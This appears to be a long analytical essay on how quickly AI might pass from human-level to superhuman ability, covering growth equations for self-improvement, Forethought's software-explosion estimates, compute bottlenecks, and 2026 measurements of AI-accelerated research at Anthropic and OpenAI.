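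AI took only three years to go from beginner to trained human level at classifying photographs, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and the test allows five guesses per picture. AI Impacts estimated beginner level from five people, some of them friends of its staff, who typically got 19 percent of the pictures wrong. For trained level, it used the better of two people who had learned many of the categories. That person got 5.1 percent wrong. One program beat the beginners in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3 percent, and another beat the trained person in 2015, with 4.5 percent.

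Millions of people play chess and a few devote their lives to it, but hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories. If there had been an ImageNet world championship, the best people might have been much harder to beat. Doing well on ImageNet also didn't guarantee seeing well. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that years after models had passed people on ImageNet, people were still better at recognising objects in real-world applications.

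### Would general ability cross the range as slowly?

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, thought the game results suggested that general AI would also take some time to get from the level of the least capable worker to that of an AI researcher. If many separate skills each cross the human range gradually, and at different times, their combination probably won't cross it much faster. She also said games might be misleading, because they resemble each other more than they resemble most work, and because faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in them.

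Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 rating points each time their computing power doubles. Moravec reported that the number of moves they could examine rose ten-millionfold over forty years, or about 23 doublings. That would account for 700 to 1,400 points, between a third and 70 percent of the distance from beginner to champion. The rest would have to come from better programs.

Brains may gain more from extra size. Grace noted that people with larger brains are slightly more intelligent on average (the correlation is about a third). Doubling brain size would be a change of about seven standard deviations, so the correlation implies a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence. She equated this gain with about 300 Elo points in chess, using a figure from Levitt's book *Genius in Chess* that she noted he had not justified. At that rate, seven doublings would take a chess player from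 beginner to champion. An AI that worked like a brain might therefore cross that range much faster than chess programs did. But the calculation extrapolates from small differences between people to a brain twice the normal size, which nobody has ever had, and Grace called the correlations problematic.

One reader of her essay made the better objection that chess champions are highly trained as well as talented, and that training may explain most of the gap between them and beginners. If so, machines could take fifty years to go from beginner to champion level in chess even though people differ little in general intelligence. This would fit Minsky's view that ordinary people have most of what a genius has.

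Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) considers another explanation, that people differ because they carry different numbers of harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine is easy to improve. If this explanation is right, the gap between an average person and Einstein would be very weak evidence of how hard it is to improve on Einstein. The post presents it as unsatisfying, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the one between that person and Einstein.

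Language models are a better test than game programs because one model has many skills. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts models and people on a single scale using technical and scientific tests. The best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own fields in 2025. The post forecasts that they will reach the level of the top performers in October 2027. Crossing the whole range would then take about five years, a tenth of the time it took in chess.

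The figure is useful, but it is based on skills that suit machines. It draws on little data about people, and it excludes tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, because these do not fit a single scale. *The shape of AGI* explains why such a scale can mislead. A model that does a job half as well as a person is probably better than people at some parts of it and much worse at others, and a larger model may improve on some parts more than others. One reader of the Rosetta Stone post objected that average people, generalists and experts are all still employable, which is hard to explain if AI has passed them.

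### Theorems and towels in late 2026

Recent progress in mathematics shows how quickly machines can cross the upper part of the human range. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. In July 2025, models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the best school pupils. Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof, found with its model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to djbinder, AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

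AI is uneven even within mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the results were full solutions, and that each result took three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. No mathematician could work nearly that fast. But the model fully solved only about 6 percent of the problems it was given.

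Progress on housework has been much slower. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, asking them to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials. Most adults would manage nearly all of them. When Figure trained the robots' model without its data on human behaviour, the success rate was only 9 percent, which supports the idea that a shortage of examples has been holding robots back.

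Companies are already trying to sell this kind of work. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco business that is betting on humanoids to clean cluttered homes, where earlier automation struggled. Experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expected wider adoption to take years. Movement is now less of an obstacle, since humanoids can sprint and box, but The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) presents laundry as the real test.

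It is harder to say whether AI has reached human level at office work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Yet the effect on the economy remained muted. One likely reason is that a benchmark task comes with instructions and the necessary files, while someone in a job also has to work out what needs doing, chase missing information and deal with the results months later. The new theorems have also had little practical effect so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct applications as of October, though he had no doubt that some of the ideas would eventually be useful.

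The strict interval might be only a year or two if the last human ability follows the pattern of mathematics, or decades if it follows the pattern of chess. A computer can check a proof, so a model can attempt a mathematical problem thousands of times and learn which attempts worked. The last ability may lack this advantage, since it takes much longer to find out, for example, whether somebody has managed a project well.

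### What this does to the six forecasts

Moravec's image of a flood rising over human abilities describes late 2026 well. Machines are well past human level at theorem proving but still mostly below it at manual skills. They reached human level in conversation earlier than he expected. His forecast of four generations of robots fits much less well, because it put abstract reasoning off until 2040.

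Minsky's views also hold up well. In 1982 he pointed out that a program could do calculus long before robots could stack blocks. The sixteen months between the Olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis also fit his view that genius is only a small step from ordinary ability, at least in mathematics. They give less support to the forecast in *Life*, whoever made it, because the models began that period at the level of the world's best school pupils, far above the average person.

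The pattern fits poorly with Vinge's story about researchers whose earlier models had been "catatonic". Models before those of late 2026 were already winning gold medals, and people had years to study machines that were superhuman at some things and poor at others. But the evidence from mathematics supports his assumption that no new obstacle lies just above the human level.

Kurzweil was right that once a machine caught up with people in their remaining strengths, it would be far ahead overall, but this undermines his own reason for expecting an "era of consolidation" after 2029. By the time a machine matches his hundred people from a shopping mall at everything, it will already be able to prove theorems that no expert could.

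Hofstadter's guess about chess has fared worst, but his old doubt about whether "superintelligent" means anything definite looks more reasonable now that a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail to make a bed properly. Hawking avoided much of the difficulty in 2015 by asking only when an AI becomes better than people at designing AI, which can be answered without deciding whether housework counts. But designing AI also takes several skills, including writing code, choosing experiments and judging whether a result is worth pursuing, and machines may overtake people at these in different years.

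## Does self-improvement speed up or slow down?

A machine that designs its own successor produces a better designer, so the next improvement should come sooner. But designers tend to make the easy improvements first, so the next one is also likely to be harder. Hanson raised this objection to Vinge in 1998, and neither of them could measure which effect was larger. A simple equation shows how much the pace of improvement depends on the answer.

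### A growth equation

Let *I* be a machine's ability, with *I* = 1 at the human level, and suppose that it grows according to

dI/dt = cI^p

The left-hand side is the ability the machine gains per year. The constant *c* is the speed of improvement at the human level. In the table it is 0.1, so a machine that matches an ordinary person improves by 10 percent a year. The exponent *p* describes how strongly greater ability speeds up progress. When ability doubles, progress becomes 2^p times as fast. Better designers raise *p*, and harder problems lower it.

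| *p* | Speed of progress after ability doubles | Time to double | Time to a tenfold gain | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 8.3 years | 43 years | 612 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 6.9 years | 23 years | 69 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 5 years | 9 years | Just under 10 years |

If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and ability passes every finite value within a finite time. With *p* = 2, this happens before the end of year 10. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

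The first doubling takes between five and eight years in all three cases. The value of *p* therefore hardly affects the interval if superhuman AI only has to be twice as able as an ordinary person, but it has a very large effect if superhuman AI has to be a thousand times as able. Nobody knows which multiple is right, or even how to measure ability in this way.

The starting speed matters as well. If *c* were a hundred times larger, a thousandfold gain would take about six years even with *p* = 0.5, sooner than the runaway in the table. Self-improvement can therefore keep slowing down and still produce superhuman AI quickly.

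Moravec worked on this equation in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a runaway, and then found that any exponent above 1 would do. But the runaway can take decades to arrive. With *p* = 1.1 and the same starting speed as in the table, it comes in year 100, and a thousandfold gain takes 50 years. This is compatible with the forty-year interval Anna expects.

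Moravec's earlier notes, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), suggest where different exponents might come from. They start by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, so *p* = 1. If computers add it instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, *p* = 2. Moravec called the starting assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect. He then tried a weaker assumption, that speed grows only as the square of knowledge, and still got a runaway, with an exponent of about 1.5.

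### Generations that get shorter

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a similar runaway in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years while people do the design work, and human-level machines then take over. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... approaches 4 but never exceeds it, so any number of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers added that if each generation were also 10 percent more intelligent, intelligence would grow without limit too.

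The arithmetic is right, but the tenth doubling would have to take 34 hours and the twentieth two minutes, including the time to manufacture the chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, examines this problem. If producing a new generation always takes at least some minimum time, ability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however much each generation gains.

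The lower limit prevents infinite ability but still allows rapid growth. Suppose *p* = 2 and the machine improves only once a year instead of continuously. By year 10 it is six times as able as a person, whereas continuous improvement would have made it infinitely able. It passes a thousand times human ability in year 15, about five years later than it would have with continuous improvement.

A delay can matter much more when everything else is fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same multiplication on their own, the reaction would have doubled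 every tenth of a second. A similar distinction applies to AI, though Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would behave like uranium. A program that can rewrite itself in an hour might gain only as much from each round of improvement as one that has to wait for a new chip factory, yet become superhuman much sooner.

### The logarithmic law

Vinge (2005) also described the opposite case in his talk on accelerating change, suggesting that the maximum effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. A logarithm rises by equal steps each time the number is multiplied by the same amount. For example, if a computer with 1,000 units of power has a maximum effectiveness of 3, one with a million has 6, and one with a trillion has 12. If hardware power doubles every two years, maximum effectiveness rises by 3 about every 20 years. Doubling it from 3 to 6 therefore takes about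 20 years, and doubling it again to 12 takes about 40.

This corresponds to *p* = 0 in the growth equation, since better machines don't speed up progress. But that assumes hardware improves at a fixed rate. If software that was twice as effective made hardware double twice as often, the same law would lead to exponential growth. Vinge instead expected software to be too poor to support radical hardware research.

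Yudkowsky called the pessimistic case an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that invests an amount of work *w* in improving itself gets back only log(*w*). With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the return is 6.908. If the AI adds this to the original investment, the return rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. He thought human evolution was evidence against such sharply diminishing returns, because later gains in ability did not seem to need exponentially more selection than earlier ones.

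The philosopher David Thorstad uses hardware figures to question the optimistic case. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. This is a fair objection to inferring intelligence from hardware growth, but it is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because people did most of the design work in those fifty years.

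The comparison also depends on the scale. As Forethought points out, chess ratings are logarithmic. Programs gained about 43 rating points a year up to 2006, a linear rise that corresponds to exponential growth of about 28 percent a year in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Changing the scale changes *p* without changing when any particular machine arrives, so anyone who says that progress is speeding up should say what they are measuring.

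### Fast thought and slow experiments

A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity, would do a year of thinking in 32 seconds. But research also involves waiting. Suppose a project takes people a year, with nine-tenths of it spent thinking and one-tenth waiting for experiments. A millionfold speed-up cuts the thinking to half a minute, but the experiments still take more than five weeks. The project goes ten times faster, and no further increase in thinking speed can raise it above that.

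Most of the gain also comes early. A mind that thinks only ten times faster than a person would finish the project 5.3 times faster. Going from ten times to a million times would take enormously more computing but wouldn't quite double the pace of research. More made this point to Vinge in 1998 when he said that fast minds would have to wait for results.

A mind that is better as well as faster can avoid some of this waiting by choosing experiments more carefully. If it needed only a tenth as many, the limit would rise from ten times to about a hundred. How much waiting is unavoidable also varies by field. A mathematician may need no experiments, while a drug trial can't finish until the patients' bodies respond. AI research is in between, because its experiments run on computers but the largest can take months.

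### Proportional gains

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers identified this assumption and called it the proportionality thesis. If each machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the sequence can continue indefinitely.

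He described three ways in which the thesis might fail:

- There may be an upper limit to intelligence.
- More intelligent systems may not be better designers.
- Returns may diminish, so that a 10 percent gain leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on.

In the last case the gains add up to only about 21 percent, however many generations follow.

Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't specify a speed. At gains of 10 percent per generation, intelligence doubles in eight generations and grows a hundredfold in 49. If each generation takes two years, that is 16 and 98 years. If generations always take the same time, the thesis leads to exponential growth. To get faster growth, Chalmers added the premise that the machines would run on much faster hardware than people do.

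Chalmers also gave a reason to expect the first step beyond the human level to be fairly easy. Most methods of building AI are what he called extendible, meaning that people can easily improve them to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them smarter. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no smarter. But if researchers reach human level with a learning program, they can probably improve the program or train it for longer. Current AI consists of learning programs, which supports a shorter interval than his own "within decades".

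Chalmers then showed that the argument works without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. It only needs some ability, such as programming, that helps a machine create systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities improve along with it only as far as they are connected to it. Programming could therefore improve faster and faster while, say, managing people improved slowly. The interval between human-level and superhuman AI would then stay long if "superhuman" means better than humans at every intellectual skill.

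### Effort and difficulty

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort put into improving it (optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). While people do all the work, the effort doesn't depend on the system's ability. Once the system does most of the work, the effort grows with its ability, and whether improvement speeds up or slows down depends on the difficulty.

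In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, growth is exponential (*p* = 1) if the difficulty of further improvement stays constant, and runs away (*p* = 2) if the difficulty halves each time intelligence doubles. By the same reasoning, *p* = 0.5 means that each doubling of intelligence makes the next improvement about 41 percent harder.

Improvements would be getting easier if a fixed team doubled a machine's ability every two years, because each doubling adds twice as much as the one before for the same effort. Moore's law is not an example of this, because the number of engineers also grew considerably. Estimating the difficulty of improvement requires comparing progress with the growing amount of research behind it.

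### Doublings of software per doubling of research

Forethought attempts this comparison for software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It considers what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the number of computers stayed fixed. Such an AI could still fall short of human level.

The paper begins with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, it runs twice as efficiently, so the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and growth would become infinite at eight months if the pattern continued. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows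 faster than the work needed for each doubling.

Forethought measures this with *r*, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. We can convert *r* into *p* as follows.

1. Let *S* be the level of software and *K* the total research to date. If each doubling of *K* brings *r* doublings of *S*, then S = K^r, in suitable units.
2. When AI does the research on a fixed number of computers, software that is twice as good does twice as much research per year. So dK/dt = aS, where *a* is a constant.
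3. The first equation gives dS/dt = rK^(r−1) × dK/dt. Since K = S^(1/r), this becomes dS/dt = arS^(2−1/r).

Therefore *p* = 2 − 1/*r*. When *r* is 1, *p* is also 1, and *p* stays below 2 however large *r* is. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that *r* stays constant.

| *r* | *p* | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
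| 0.5 | 0 | Twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 1.67 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months |

Forethought collected estimates of *r* from several fields, many of them by Epoch AI. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought raised its overall guess to between 1 and 4, because these estimates leave out some kinds of progress, such as new abilities. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more computers to experiment with and these AIs would not.

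A range of 0.5 to 2 covers times from 85 years to 3.3 months. The estimate improves on analogies with early humans or cognitive scientists, but it hardly narrows the disagreement between Anna and Boris.

The starting speed is less uncertain, though still a guess. Forethought estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months in 2025. The computers that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so Forethought expected automated research to shorten the doubling time to a month or two. Starting at that pace, even an *r* of 0.7 would bring a thirtyfold improvement in a little under a year.

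However, a thousandfold improvement in efficiency could just mean a thousand times as many copies of the same mind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this kind of model a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower limit, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent. That is reasonable, but the step from more researchers to better ones matters most for superhuman AI, and *r* doesn't directly measure it.

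### Limited computing power

The main objection to the idea of runaway software improvement is that AI researchers have to test their ideas on computers. If the number of computers is fixed, millions of extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection in economic terms. Economists have measured how easily labour can replace equipment in other industries. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make software progress 2 to 100 times faster, depending on the estimate. A figure from American manufacturing implies about six times. Any limit, however high, would prevent a runaway, because beyond some point better researchers would make no difference.

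The interval between human-level and superhuman AI could be short even if ideas became harder to find. Six times the pace of 2025 is a doubling every month, and thirty times is one every six days. Progress would slow from there, but a few months at such speeds might be enough to reach superhuman AI.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a high ceiling. The industrial estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by a factor of about two, while automated research could increase it many thousandfold. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Sceptics can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Forethought answers that progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer of those experiments because the largest models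 grew faster than the supply of computers. This is a good point, but the models were growing throughout, and each new size may have brought its own easy discoveries, which would run out if the supply of computers were fixed.

Direct evidence from AI companies is mixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers can substitute for computing power fairly easily in their basic model, but not in a second model that accounts for the growing size of leading systems. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that accounting for computing power cuts the returns to research to about a third, which is below the level needed for runaway improvement. It proposes settling the question with experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers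 different computing budgets.

Training time also limits the pace, since each new generation may take months to train. Forethought thinks this would delay runaway self-improvement rather than prevent it. If training became thirty times more efficient, a company could make the next model ten times larger and still train it in a third of the time.

Forethought put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 percent despite the shortage of computing power. It defined an explosion as a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training computation in under a year, so superhuman AI might arrive quickly without one. These numbers are also less reliable than they look. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later analysis, complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses from five laboratory employees.

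### The six thinkers on the model

Forethought notes that, of the six, Moravec and Kurzweil wrote down equations for an intelligence explosion. The exponents below are still inferences, based on dates for Moravec's published forecasts and on the thinkers' words for the others.

| Thinker | His description | Exponent it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky | "Exponential learning growth" | 1, if he meant the word exactly |
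| Vinge, main forecast | Each better mind follows sooner than the last | Above 1 |
| Vinge, if software disappoints | Software rises with the logarithm of hardware | 0 |
| Moravec, published forecasts | Computers double in power, at slowly shortening intervals | 1 or slightly above |
| Kurzweil | Exponential growth whose rate also rises | Above 1, but no fixed value |
| Hawking | Redesign at an "ever increasing rate" | Anything above 0 |
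| Hofstadter, before 2023 | Machines approach the human level from below | None, because of a ceiling near *I* = 1 |

Hawking's phrase is the least informative, since it fits even the first row of the opening table, where a thousandfold gain takes 612 years.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns resembles a special case that Moravec solved in 2003, in which growth is faster than any exponential but remains finite, as Kurzweil insists it will. At the first table's starting speed, a thousandfold gain would take about 21 years. Kurzweil's "era of consolidation" after 2029 is a claim about *c*, not *p*, since he thought the first human-level machines would be poor at research.

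Hofstadter's old view requires a limit on ability, which the equation doesn't include. Forethought considers a limit just above the human level unlikely, partly because humans are only the first animals intelligent enough to do science, and there is no reason the first should be the best possible. Since 2023 Hofstadter has feared rapid progress, but nothing he has said implies a particular exponent.

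Vinge's hard takeoff requires rapid improvement at the start as well as a high exponent. With *p* = 2, the first doubling takes half of the total time before the runaway. For the whole process to fit into 100 hours, a machine that had just reached the human level would have to double its ability in the first 50. Later acceleration can't supply that initial speed, so it would have to come from something already in place when the machine arrived, such as the spare computing power that Vinge expected to be available if the software came late.

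## What automated AI research shows so far

Every argument for a rapid transition assumes that AI will speed up the work of making AI. Until recently, people mostly had to guess by how much. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures about their own researchers, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining private data.

The numbers range from 1.4 to 52, largely because they measure different things. If AI helps people write code eight times faster, they may finish their research only twice as fast, because they also have to decide what to try and wait for results. If all of a company's researchers work twice as fast, its models may improve only a little faster, because progress also depends on how many computers the company has. The time between human-level and superhuman AI depends on how fast the models improve.

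### Faster coding

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code. Favaro and Clark called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

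Suppose writing code takes two-fifths of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. Coding then takes a twentieth of the original project time and everything else still takes three-fifths, so the researcher finishes projects about 1.5 times as fast. If each project needs as much code as before, the researcher also merges about 1.5 times as much code per day. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so either their projects have sped up by more than 1.5 times or they are writing a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write in 2024.

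Some of this code is certainly extra. In April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless concluded from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Every economic model he tried gave that result, but he assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

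Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. METR (2026) surveyed technical staff, and the median estimates were that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The estimate of value is probably more relevant, because people may work faster but also take on more tasks that matter less. Both surveys rely on people imagining how they would do the same work without AI, which they are not very good at. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, among other things, and thought it provided little evidence about risk.

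Experiments would give better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) tried to repeat a study in which developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said working without it was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If people leave out the tasks on which AI helps them most, the study will underestimate the benefit.

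### What the agents can do alone

Anthropic also tests each new Claude model directly, by giving it a program that trains a small AI and asking it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about three times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program is, so the 52-times figure doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic can train a real model. The comparison between the two Claude models is still fair, because both started from the same code.

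In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

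Choosing the problem may be the most important part of research. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and asked its models what to do next. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

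OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly describes how much researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Before June, their total running time had been less than the humans'. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028.

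These figures don't show that research sped up overall. An agent can spend three days on something useless, and OpenAI's researchers had more computers in 2026 as well as better agents, so the added computers could also explain the extra experiments. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did hardly any high-level planning. OpenAI itself expected overall progress to lag behind its measurements.

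### Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring what matters for the interval. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. It concluded that Anthropic's models had probably been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

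The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

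METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which someone would need to predict whether the acceleration will continue. METR took no payment, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position might be expected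 to exaggerate its progress.

In this case Anthropic was more cautious than its evaluator, METR. In August Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

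Even if the index is right, its recent rise might be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, conceded that the released models alone could be read as showing a jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the design of AI and the improved AI does the next round.) He thought the unreleased models ruled this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted quite well. A company may get a jump only once, by training a larger model, while a steeper trend keeps adding to the total.

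Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures, apparently caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Performance jumped with these models and then improved two to three times as fast as before. People invented the technique, which shows that progress can speed up considerably without any self-improvement by AI.

Anthropic also cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete. Their length has been doubling every four months, instead of every seven as before. Anthropic's own examples don't show this acceleration, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length grew 22-fold in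 the first year and eightfold in the second.

### From faster models back to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued roughly that if Anthropic's models really are improving twice as fast, its researchers must have sped up by much more than that.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training computation. If algorithms alone cause the acceleration, they have to improve two to three times as fast.
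2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the work makes progress only √2 times as fast, so the work has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, researchers now need a speed-up of perhaps ten times.

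We can check the first step with an estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) that better algorithms make AI about six times more efficient each year. If training computation also grows fourfold a year, the combined improvement is 24-fold. Doubling that rate of progress would mean a 576-fold improvement (24 × 24) each year. If computation still grew fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 144-fold, which is about 2.8 times as many doublings a year as before.

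The answer is lower if Anthropic's earlier progress relied less on computation. If computation contributed almost nothing to the old rate, algorithms need to improve only twice as fast, and the second step gives a fourfold speed-up.

The second step is more of a guess. If computers matter twice as much as researchers, the work has to speed up by the cube of 2.8, or about 22. Cotra thought a figure of ten fitted surprisingly well with the figure of about twelve that Anthropic staff had reported informally, but staff reports are not very reliable, as the earlier surveys showed.

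Cotra compared a tenfold speed-up in research work to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubted that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. Yet such a speed-up would only double the pace of progress, which fits More's objection to Vinge about having to wait for experiments.

Computing power is still scarce in these companies. OpenAI counted it among the limits on progress and thought it might matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power its researchers used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. They moved about 85 percent of the freed computing power to other models. This is what we would expect if researchers had more experiments than they had computing power to run, and faster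 agents will give them more experiments.
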